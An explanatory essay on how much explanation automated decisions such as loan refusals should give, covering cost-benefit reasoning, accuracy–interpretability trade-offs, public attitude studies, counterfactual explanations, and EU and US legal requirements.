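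Zerilli and colleagues reject the argument from scale. They say that a supreme court's ruling also affects millions of people, and that we should ask for more explanation from any decision-maker with more influence, human or machine, because the stakes are higher. This principle seems right, but accepting it means accepting much of the argument from scale in practice. A supreme court, unlike a loan officer, publishes long written reasons. If reach determines how much a decision-maker must explain, a model that handles every application at a large bank should have to explain more than any of the officers it replaced.

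They also reject the argument that machines need closer scrutiny because nobody can punish them. People need the threat of punishment because they have motives that can lead them to act badly, and software has no such motives. But the companies that build and sell the software do. A developer that expects to save money by skipping a test has a motive much like a careless official's, and outsiders can hold the developer to account only if they can find out what its product does.

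### What would settle the dispute?

Researchers could resolve parts of this disagreement by gathering evidence. Peters wrote in 2022 that he knew of no study that had directly compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. Researchers could show volunteers 50 loan decisions made by either a loan officer or a model, with explanations, and ask them to predict the next 50 by the same officer or model. A second group would see the decisions without the explanations, so that researchers could measure how much the explanations help. This would apply Zerilli's proposed test directly. Repeating the study some months later would show whether officers' decisions come to match the reasons they have given, as Peters expects.

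Researchers could also have people try to explain how a judge and an algorithm make decisions, then ask how much explanation they want from each. If losing the illusion of understanding makes people stricter with judges, that would suggest they want better explanations from everyone. If it makes them more lenient with algorithms, they may have wanted only to feel that they understood.

Bonezzi and colleagues warn that society may lose out if it holds accurate algorithms to stricter standards than it does less accurate people. Young replies that this argument depends on showing that the algorithms are more accurate at tasks like hiring and sentencing.

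Experiments can't settle how much a reason is worth to someone when it doesn't change the outcome. Suppose a model wrongly refuses fewer applicants than the officers did, but the bank can't tell applicants why they were refused. People who care most about results will want the bank to use it. Someone who agrees with Maclure will think the bank has wronged even the applicants it was right to refuse, because it exercised power over them without giving a reason they could examine. People can also disagree about who should bear the risk while the facts are uncertain. Requiring more explanation from machines until they have been shown to work well protects applicants from unfamiliar errors, but it may also expose them for longer to the errors that officers already make.

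## How should the stakes change the demand for explanation?

Explanations take time and money. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes, but would also see fewer patients. New doctors therefore have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors usually don't. The same reasoning applies to software. If the law required a smart toaster to explain why it stopped toasting, a company might not bother to make one. But people might accept a slightly less accurate loan system if it let them check whether the bank discriminates.

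### When an explanation is worth requiring

Doshi-Velez and colleagues name three conditions under which society expects people to explain a decision. One condition is that the decision affects someone else. An investor who loses a client's money may well owe the client an explanation, but she owes nobody an explanation for losing her own. Another condition is that knowing whether the decision was a mistake would be useful, because someone could then get compensation or decide better next time. A casino has no use for a winning gambler's reasons, since it can't reclaim the money and the same situation won't recur.

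There must also be some reason to suspect a mistake. A surgeon might postpone an operation because of the phase of the moon, or a lender might refuse a loan without looking at the applicant's credit report. Two applicants who seem identical might get different answers. The decider might also stand to profit from a bad decision, as company directors sometimes do.

These conditions are matters of degree, and one can partly make up for another. If a decision has caused a serious injury that someone could easily put right, weaker evidence of a mistake is enough for people to demand an explanation. If the evidence of a mistake is strong, they may demand one even when the harm is small.

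High stakes alone don't always create a duty to explain. American judges must give reasons for a criminal sentence, but nobody can make a jury explain why it believed a witness, even when the verdict depended on that testimony. One argument for this exception is that jurors who had to answer to the public might choose popular verdicts over legally correct ones. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that software doesn't feel public pressure, so this argument doesn't justify exempting it.

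If people need some grounds for suspicion before they can demand an explanation, errors that show up only across many decisions, such as a magistrate's harshness towards untidy defendants, can go unchallenged. American discrimination law partly addresses this. In areas such as housing and employment, statistics showing that decisions disproportionately exclude a group can be enough to make the decider explain them.

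Waiting until a decision looks suspicious before asking for an explanation is also harder with software. A doctor can usually give her reasons years later if a patient sues, but a program can explain an old decision only if its designers made it store the necessary information. So before anyone complains, a bank has to decide how much its model will be able to explain. It doesn't yet know which decisions will be wrong, but it knows roughly how much harm a wrong one would do. The stakes are therefore a more useful guide for software than for people.

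### Fitting the explanation to the context

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) proposes a procedure for deciding how much explanation an AI system should provide. The organisation first describes the context: who will receive the explanation, what harm the system could do, what the law requires, and whether the system needs explanations to work safely or win its users' trust. It then identifies the available technical tools. Finally, it chooses how much to explain about the system in general and about individual decisions, taking the costs into account. The more harm a system could do, the more explanation is usually justified. Investigators of a fatal crash need a detailed account, while someone wondering why Netflix recommended a series needs very little. The EU's AI Act follows a similar idea by setting stricter requirements for systems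 in higher risk classes.

Beaudouin and colleagues list seven kinds of cost.

| Cost | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Design | Engineers have to build explanations into each product, sometimes differently for each country |
| Lower accuracy | A bank keeps a simpler model because it can't explain a better one |
| Keeping records | A self-driving car produces so much data that its recorder might hold only the last three hours |
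| Trade secrets | Competitors learn how a product works |
| Conflict with other aims | Criminals learn how to avoid a fraud detector |
| Less freedom in later decisions | A bank has to apply its stated reason to a later case that it doesn't suit |
| Slower innovation | A new product is delayed while its makers add explanations |

Some of these costs can also be seen as benefits. Peters values human reasons partly because they commit people to deciding later cases in the same way, which the table counts as a loss of freedom. Other costs arise because one protection conflicts with another. European privacy rules generally discourage the storage of travellers' data at automatic passport gates. As a result, a traveller whom the gate rejects may be unable to find out why, and testers may be unable to check whether the gate makes more mistakes with some skin colours.

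Beaudouin and colleagues say that explanations are socially useful only if their total benefits exceed their total costs. Many of these benefits and costs can't be measured in money, so they suggest scoring each as low, medium or high. A company that scores its own product has a reason to rate the costs high and the benefits low. For risky systems, they therefore want an independent regulator to review the company's assessment.

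Most of the costs of explanation don't depend much on how important a decision is. Storing the record of a £500,000 mortgage costs no more than storing that of a £500 loan. But lower accuracy does more harm when more is at stake. Beaudouin and colleagues cite estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1–2% of the world's GDP, and that authorities seize less than 1% of that money under existing controls. Banks haven't adopted more accurate detectors partly because the results are hard to explain. If a better detector caught even slightly more of these transfers, society could lose a lot by insisting on one that investigators can fully understand.

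### A worked example

A simple calculation shows why these two kinds of cost need different treatment. The figures are invented for illustration.

- e is the error rate of the most accurate model.
- d is the extra error from using a more explainable model instead.
- g is the share of errors that an explanation lets someone correct.
- h is the harm done by each error that nobody corrects.
- c is the cost of each explanation.

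Without explanations, the expected harm per decision is e × h. With explanations, the error rate rises to e + d, but people correct a share g of the errors. Explanation therefore pays when

[e − (e + d)(1 − g)] × h > c

Suppose the best model is wrong 5% of the time, an explanation lets someone correct a fifth of those errors, and each explanation costs $1.

| Extra error (d) | Uncorrected errors per 100,000 decisions, without explanations | The same, with explanations | Explanation pays if an error does harm worth |
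| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5,000 | 4,000 | more than $100 |
| 1 percentage point | 5,000 | 4,800 | more than $500 |
| 2 percentage points | 5,000 | 5,600 | never |

In the last row, explanations become less worthwhile as the stakes rise. If each error does $10,000 of harm, explanations add $60 of expected harm to every decision, on top of their $1 cost. High stakes can justify spending more on explanations, but not a loss of accuracy that leaves more errors uncorrected, because each of those errors also does more harm.

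The largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is eg/(1 − g), which is 1.25 percentage points in this example. If explanations let people correct half the errors instead of a fifth, it would be 5 points. If the best model were wrong only 1% of the time and explanations still let people correct a fifth of its errors, it would be 0.25 points. So the better the model, the less accuracy we should give up to understand it, unless explanations also become better at revealing errors.

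Doshi-Velez and colleagues' conditions fit into this calculation. If nobody can act on an explanation, g is zero and explanation is never worth its cost. Suspicion matters because decisions that look suspicious are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a tenth of decisions look suspicious and contain half of all errors, so that a quarter of the suspicious decisions are wrong. Explaining only those decisions is worth the cost if an error does more than $20 of harm, provided that explaining doesn't require a less accurate model.

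This saves money but doesn't avoid the loss of accuracy. If the bank has to use a model that is wrong 6% of the time so that it can explain the suspicious decisions, it makes 6,000 errors instead of 5,000. Explanations then let people correct a fifth of the 3,000 errors that look suspicious, which leaves 5,400. The bank's customers would be better off with the more accurate model and no explanations.

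The calculation also assumes that explanations never persuade anyone to overturn a correct decision. If they did so in 1% of the 95,000 correct decisions, they would create 950 new errors and cancel almost all the benefit, even if the explainable model were as accurate as the best one. Explanation would then pay only if an error did more than $2,000 of harm. Misleading explanations could easily lead people to overturn more than 1% of correct decisions.

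### Do explainable models lose accuracy?

An organisation can often explain a decision without changing its model, as the bank does when it says £45,000 would have been enough. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest treating the program that explains a model as separate from the model. Regulators could then measure how often the two agree, including after small changes to the facts of a case. The law could require faithful explanations for a certain share of decisions and let the model use more complicated reasoning for the few that need it.

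Rudin denies that choosing an interpretable model has to mean losing accuracy. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box (a model too complex to follow) for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. This would rule out most black boxes for such decisions, partly because it is very hard to prove that no such interpretable model exists.

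Rudin's view has good support where the data come in tables, as they do in most loan applications. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven interpretable models with seven commonly used ones on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. Their interpretable models were additive, like the bank's scorecard, but used curves instead of a fixed number of points per £1,000. For example, income might add many points up to £30,000 and very few after that. A person can look at each curve separately to see how that factor affects the score.

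The result depends on which interpretable model someone uses. *XNNTab* (2025) tested several on seven datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. The best black box beat the better of two traditional interpretable methods, logistic regression and a decision tree, by 0.015 to 0.190. XNNTab, a new neural network that its designers call fully interpretable, did slightly better than the best black box on one dataset, trailed by no more than 0.02 on five, and trailed by 0.064 on the last. These scores aren't error rates, so we can't put them directly into the calculation. But gaps of one or two points could matter in that calculation, and "similar accuracy" may not be similar enough when explanations help correct only a few errors.

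*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison in which black boxes were more accurate, but only by a limited amount. It also describes research on real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and that interpretable models weren't inherently more explainable. If that is right, an organisation could give up some accuracy and still not get a better explanation.

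Interpretable models may have other drawbacks even when they are just as accurate. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets, so their results don't show what is lost by giving up a black box. Methods that search for especially simple models took much longer to train. On yes-or-no problems such as approving a loan, one additive method did slightly better than the rest. But the researchers couldn't predict from the properties of the data which method would do best, so a bank would probably have to try several.

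The trade-off seems more serious for images, language and other data with many inputs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers trained small language models with most of their internal connections set to zero. The parts of the network that carried out simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text about as well, and so were much easier to study. Removing more connections made the models easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved on both counts, so the trade-off isn't fixed. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this kind of training needs far more computing power than ordinary training, and it is still difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of active connections, far fewer than the strongest language models have.

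A bank that uses a table of facts about each applicant should have to show that its black-box model is more accurate than an explainable one by enough to matter. But a hospital that uses a large network to read scans may have to choose between accuracy and explanation.

### What the public prefers

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of attitudes to explainable AI, with 2,475 participants in total. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in 20 different uses, assuming that it was accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Representative samples in the United States and Britain gave average ratings of about 3.7, and rated explainability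 about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones.

These uses differed in many ways besides the stakes, so another study varied the stakes within the same five uses, including allocating vaccines and choosing whom to hire. People again wanted explanations more when the stakes were high, and also when the AI was handing out something scarce.

The researchers then asked participants to mark their preference on a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants leaned towards accuracy, and more so when the stakes were high. In a representative sample of 1,344 Americans, however, the effect of the stakes was extremely small.

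The worked example shows that these attitudes, which Nussberger and colleagues call "capricious", could be consistent. Higher stakes make explanations more valuable if they don't reduce accuracy, but more harmful if they reduce it by too much. Someone could therefore want explanations most for parole and vaccines, and also be least willing to accept extra mistakes there.

The slider doesn't show how much accuracy people would give up. A clear explanation from an AI that is "not at all accurate" is of little use, so it isn't surprising that people avoided that end. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of fewer mistakes, which may have made it more appealing.

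### The citizens' juries

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied people who had more time to think. In 2019, two groups of 18 members of the British public, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, spent five days hearing from experts and discussing the question. They then voted on which of three systems to use for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants, and predicting whether offenders would commit another crime.

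| System | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Hiring | Criminal justice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as human experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than human experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In medicine, jurors overwhelmingly chose accuracy. In hiring, most preferred the compromise, mainly because 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose it. The Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems. In criminal justice, the most explainable system got the most votes, even though it performed worse than human experts.

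### Why medicine and criminal justice came apart

A mistake about a stroke can kill someone, and a mistake about an offender can put the wrong person in jail or let a dangerous one go free. The stakes are high in both cases, and the jurors chose between similar levels of accuracy, so neither stakes nor accuracy explains the difference.

One reason may be that explanations are more useful to people in some cases than in others. A stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment quickly, and jurors noted that doctors don't usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke. One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". But jurors thought that an offender could use an explanation to change his behaviour, and that a rejected job applicant could use one to improve her next application. The calculation leaves out this benefit, because the benefit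 doesn't depend on anyone having made a mistake.

Jurors also trusted the data on crime and hiring less. One wrote that accuracy mattered less in criminal justice because the data were "so subjective anyway". This seems a good reason to discount claims of high accuracy. Doctors can often find out later whether a patient had a stroke, but a model that predicts reoffending may learn from arrest records, which show whom the police arrested rather than who committed crimes. If the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, the model could predict arrests very accurately but crimes much less accurately. An explanation might reveal this by showing that the model relied on the offender's address.

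People have more reason to ask for an explanation when the decider's interests conflict with their own. An applicant and an employer may want different decisions, whereas a patient and a hospital usually want the same diagnosis. Jurors thought accuracy in hiring would mainly help recruitment companies. They also didn't think there was always one best person for the job, so it was unclear what a more accurate system would get right.

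The difference may also come partly from who the jurors heard from. In the medical cases, the witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supported people after strokes. In the other cases, jurors heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, rather than from applicants or offenders. The patient may have made the value of an accurate match more vivid. Thirty-six people are also too few to establish what the British public thinks.

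van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policymakers should set different rules for different fields, rather than giving everyone the same right to an explanation. The jurors' reasons suggest what should distinguish those fields. Explanation deserves more weight where people can use it, where the decider may have different interests from the person affected, and where nobody can easily check whether the decision was right. Doshi-Velez and colleagues similarly recommend explanation where the goal is hard to define and the inputs may be wrong, and statistics on results where success is easy to measure.

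### What the calculation leaves out

The worked example assumes that we know the error rates. But a model can do well in tests for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a program that learned to tell wolves from dogs partly by looking for snow in the background. On similar photographs, it might beat a program that relied on the animals' features, but then mistake a dog in a snowy park for a wolf. An explanation that highlighted the snow would reveal the problem before anyone relied on the program. People who choose an explainable model may therefore give up less accuracy than it seems, particularly if conditions are likely to change.

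Nussberger and colleagues raise a related worry, which the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls "intellectual debt". Doctors can prescribe a drug that works without knowing why, but then they may not foresee that it is dangerous when combined with another drug. Hospitals could have the same problem if one AI system diagnoses patients and another uses the diagnoses to decide who gets treatment.

The calculation also leaves out who pays. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs an applicant $5,000 but costs the bank $50 in lost profit. If explanations don't reduce accuracy, each one saves applicants an average of $50. It saves the bank 50 cents and costs it $1, so the bank has no financial reason to provide it. This is a strong argument for legally requiring explanations when the person at risk doesn't choose the system.

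Finally, the calculation leaves out Maclure's argument that people who exercise power over others owe them reasons. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a right to explanations because they need them to look after their own interests when dealing with powerful institutions. An applicant might use an explanation to plan her finances, even if the bank was right to refuse her. A stronger view is that giving someone reasons is part of respecting her, whether or not she can use them. On this view, the bank must give the reason it acted on, because inventing a plausible one would fail to respect her.

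Beaudouin and colleagues note that French law requires explanations for ending some contracts, particularly jobs and leases, but that a grocer doesn't have to explain why he has stopped selling a brand of crisps. Legal scholars say the wider duty to inform the other party to a contract comes partly from good faith. Losing a home or a job does serious harm, but the duty to explain also seems to be stronger when one side relies on the other and can't easily go elsewhere.

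It is hard to say how much accuracy we should give up to show people respect. In the worked example, an explainable model that makes two percentage points more errors would give all 100,000 people a reason, but would leave 600 more of them with a wrong decision. That seems a bad exchange for stroke patients, who would probably rather have the right treatment. It is easier to defend when a court decides whom to keep in jail, because the court uses force against people who must accept its decision. But the extra errors would also keep some people in jail who should have gone home, and an explanation of the mistake might not make them feel more respected.

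## Who is owed an explanation, and what should it contain?

When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may want to know why, and so may the loan officer who works with the model, the developer who built it, a regulator, and a judge if the case goes to court. Each has different decisions to make, so an explanation that helps one can be useless or misleading to another.

### What applicants want to know

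An applicant who is refused a loan has to decide whether to challenge the refusal, change something and apply again, or try another lender. Wachter and colleagues think an explanation should help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show what she could change to get a better result next time.

Members of the public describe much the same uses. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants discussed imaginary systems for credit scoring, hiring, stroke diagnosis and law enforcement. They wanted explanations so that they could spot wrong data and prepare an appeal. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," said one American, while another pointed out that an explanation might show someone she had no reason to appeal. Some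 cared more about improving their chances next time. Participants in Germany worried that someone wrongly rejected by a system would have no recourse, particularly if every company used the same system.

Participants didn't always want an explanation. One expected not to understand it and would have chosen the most accurate system as long as she could discuss her score with someone. Others thought nobody needs an explanation for a parking fine if a photograph clearly shows the car. The workshops lasted three hours and dealt with situations most participants had not faced in daily life, so they are better evidence of what people expect to do with an explanation than of what refused applicants do with a real letter.

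### The nearest application that would succeed

A counterfactual explanation suits an applicant who wants to try again, because it describes a change that would have worked. Wachter and colleagues find one by searching for the smallest change to her application that would reach the score she needs. Call her real application x and a changed version x′. The model gives the changed version a score of f(x′), the target score is y′, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two applications. A computer looks for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

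λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The left-hand part penalizes missing the target, and the right-hand part penalizes changing the application. The number λ (lambda) sets how much a miss matters. The computer solves the problem with a small λ, then keeps raising λ and solving again until the score is close enough to the target.

Measuring distance requires a common scale, since a month in a job isn't comparable with £1,000 of income. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by a measure of how much that fact varies among the people in the data, and add up the results:

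d(x, x′) = sum of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k over every fact k

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. For income, it is the median of the gaps between each person's income and the median income.

On the bank's scorecard, an applicant gets one point for each £1,000 of income and one for each month in the job, up to 24 months, and loses ten for each missed payment. The applicant has 26 points and needs 41. Suppose the MAD is £10,000 for income and six months for time in the job. If more than half of the bank's applicants have never missed a payment, the MAD for missed payments is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so suppose the bank counts one missed payment as a distance of 2.

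She then gains 10 points per unit of distance by changing her income, 6 by changing her time in the job, and 5 by removing the missed payment. Income gains the most points per unit, so the search changes nothing else. With λ at 0.01, the search gives an income of £40,000, which leaves her five points short because the penalty for missing the target score is still small. With λ at 0.1 it gives £44,500, and with λ at 1 it gives £44,950. As λ rises further, the result approaches £45,000.

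### Several true answers

Other changes would also have brought her to exactly 41 points.

| Change | Distance | Distance if the MAD for time in the job is 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income of £45,000 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 21 months in the job | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Income of £40,000 and 11 months in the job | 1.83 | 1.42 |
| Income of £35,000 and no missed payment | 2.50 | 2.50 |

All four statements are true, and which is nearest depends on the bank's other applicants. If they vary more in how long they have been in their jobs, waiting 15 months becomes a smaller change than earning £15,000 more. Nearness doesn't depend on the applicant's own prospects. She may have no hope of a 50% pay rise but fully expect to be in the same job in 15 months. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that giving people several different counterfactuals will often be more helpful than giving only the nearest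 one.

Some distance measures can also produce absurd answers. Wachter and colleagues tried several on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. When they squared the differences without putting them on a common scale, some answers included impossible grade averages, such as −1.6 and 8.4. The formula above gave realistic grades and exam scores and changed fewer facts at a time. But one of its answers was that a Black student would have had an average predicted grade if she had scored 33.5 in the exam and been white.

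No student can act on that. A bank could tell its software to leave out facts that applicants can't change, such as race, age or a payment they missed years ago. This would make the advice more practical but also remove evidence. The answer about the Black student shows that the network's prediction depended on her race, which she would need to know to challenge it. Wachter and colleagues warn that race may still have influenced a decision even if a counterfactual leaves race unchanged, because each counterfactual describes only some of the facts that mattered.

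Similarly, the loan applicant can't undo the missed payment, but she can check whether it really happened. If the bank recorded it by mistake, she can have it corrected, though that alone wouldn't get her the loan. Wachter and colleagues' method ignores how facts affect one another, so its advice about the future can be misleading. They defend this partly on the grounds that people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their records, and a mistake in one entry needn't affect the others.

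A counterfactual also describes only the model that made the decision, so it doesn't guarantee a future result. If the applicant waits 15 months and the bank has raised the pass mark to 45 by then, it will refuse her again, even though the original statement was true.

### Whether people understand the answer

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested 127 volunteers on a simple system that judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. People who read counterfactual explanations predicted the system's decisions better than people who got no explanation, but no better than those who read causal ones. They were still more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, and trusted them more. People also understood explanations more easily when they were about categories rather than quantities, so a bank's explanation may be harder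 to understand if it mainly gives a figure.

So a bank can't judge its letters by asking whether customers like them. It would learn more by testing whether customers realise that reaching £45,000 by changing employer wouldn't be enough.

The reader also has to know what the facts in an explanation mean. Wachter and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicted diabetes. One of the resulting explanations was that a woman's risk score would have been 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3. Her doctor might find this useful, but most patients would not.

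### The loan officer and the developer

Suppose a carpenter who has run his own business for ten years applies to the same bank. He earns £35,000 and has never missed a payment. The application form asks only about time with an employer, so the software records zero months in his job. He scores 35 and the bank refuses him. The bank could truthfully tell him that he would have got the loan if he earned £41,000, but this would hide the mistake.

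The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the score, ask for more documents or refer the case to someone else. If he can see that the carpenter got 35 points for income and none for time in his job, he can compare this with ten years of tax returns and find the error. He could easily miss the zero in a list of a hundred factors. A fluent paragraph about the carpenter's "limited employment history" could be worse, because it would make the error sound like a good reason. The officer also needs to know what kinds of applicant the model tends to get wrong.

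The developer has to decide what to fix. If she looks only at this refusal, she might correct the carpenter's record and leave the form as it is. She needs to see all the refusals with zero months in the job and rerun them with the real figures. The carpenter would then score 59 and pass easily. For a neural network, she might also have to examine calculations that would mean nothing to him. Wachter and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers have mostly designed explanations for this kind of work, while legal scholars have wanted ones that help people judge whether a decision was lawful and who is responsible for it.

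A simpler model that imitates the bank's could mislead the developer if it doesn't copy the odd treatment of the self-employed.

### Regulators and courts

A regulator has to decide whether the bank can go on using the model. Individual letters are poor evidence because the bank could give every self-employed applicant a true statement about income without mentioning the form. The regulator would do better to compare refusal rates for employed and self-employed people with similar incomes and payment records, then submit altered files to the model to see whether its decisions change. Wachter and colleagues also think large-scale statistics are generally better than explanations of individual decisions for finding systematic bias.

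The bank also chooses how to measure distance, which gives it some control over what its counterfactuals reveal. Suppose its model uses applicants' addresses. If the bank assigns a very large distance to any change of address, the search will almost always find some other change first. The bank could then send thousands of true explanations without ever mentioning addresses. A regulator should therefore run its own search instead of relying on the bank's.

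A judge usually has to decide whether one past decision was lawful and what the person lost because of it. If a bank used a model to refuse an application, the judge needs the data and the version of the model that the bank used at the time. An explanation based on a later version could describe that version accurately but give the wrong reasons for the refusal.

Courts often use counterfactuals themselves when they assess losses, by asking what would have happened without the error. The carpenter would have got the loan, so the error caused his loss. If the other applicant's missed payment turned out to be a clerical mistake, the bank should correct it. But she would find it harder to claim for the loss of the loan, because she would still have fallen five points short without the mistake.

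### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person consents. If a bank relies on a contract or consent to decide a loan application this way, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, but the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has since found one in Article 15.

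The case was the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her, and the information it sent her suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the agency should give her, among other things, the formula and her value on each factor. He also thought it should give her a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the explanation.

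The CJEU ruled that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It held that neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency has to tell her which of her data it used, however complicated the calculation, and explain any difference between the real assessment and the result it gave her. The CJEU added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

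The sentence about £45,000 probably wouldn't be enough by itself, because it doesn't tell the applicant that the bank also used her missed payment and her time in the job. A letter that seems likely to meet the CJEU's requirements could still be short:

*We used your income, your time in your current job and your record of missed payments. You scored 26 points and needed 41. If nothing else had changed, you would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 or after 21 months in your job. Your missed payment cost you ten points, but you would not have got the loan without it. If any of these facts are wrong, or you think we should consider something else, you can ask a member of staff to review the decision.*

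With a similar letter, the carpenter would learn that the bank thinks he has spent no time in his job.

Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold part of its method as a trade secret must show that part to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer can see. The CJEU also held that Austria couldn't keep a rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

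A bank can't necessarily avoid these duties by having an officer approve each score. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU held in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. But if the officer really weighs the score against other evidence, these duties may not apply. From 20 November 2026, a new EU directive on consumer credit will let consumers ask for an explanation and a human review whenever a lender uses automated processing of their data to assess their creditworthiness, even if a person makes the final decision.

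### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to design these systems so that the organisations using them, such as the bank, can interpret their output. Developers must also provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The loan officer in the carpenter's case needed much of this information.

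Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask an organisation for a clear explanation of the main elements of a decision it based on a high-risk AI system, and of the system's role in that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person asking, and she must think it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human made the final decision, but it applies only where no other EU law already gives her the same right.

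These articles don't do much for loan applicants yet. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the main requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 13, will now apply to credit assessment from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

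It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The article is in a different part of the Act, most of which has applied since 2 August 2026, so on a literal reading people may already have this right. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the part with the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Legal 500 adds that high-risk systems already in use when the requirements start will fall under the Act only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards. For now, a loan applicant should probably rely on the GDPR.

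### American notices of refusal

The American rules on credit are narrower but more precise. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give her specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or didn't score enough points.

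The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her, or what she could change.

The CFPB used to have guidance on applying these rules to AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders had to give specific and accurate reasons even when they used complex algorithms. Another circular warned lenders not to rely on the reasons printed on sample forms if these didn't match their actual reasons. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the notice as saying that the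 withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that the CFPB should not enforce or rely on the guidance.

The regulation itself is still in force. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires lenders that use scoring systems to give the actual reasons for a refusal, and makes no exception for complicated systems. So a lender that can't find out why its model rejected an applicant can't comply.

The CFPB has since changed other parts of Regulation B. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, one change that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discrimination because of its effect on a group, even if the lender hadn't intended to discriminate. Without the test, someone who complains of discrimination under these rules has more need to show what caused the decisions, and a notice containing four short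 phrases is unlikely to help much.

### What human deciders must explain

Regulation B applies to loan officers as well as models. If a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to facts in the applicant's record that that person reviewed. If a model screens applications and an officer reviews those that pass, the reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant failed. This is close to the single standard that Zerilli and colleagues defend.

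The rule is much easier to enforce against a model than against an officer, though, because testers can rerun the model on altered files. If an officer refuses someone because of her address, he can cite her income instead, which he may well have reviewed, and it would be very hard to prove that he had left out the principal reason.

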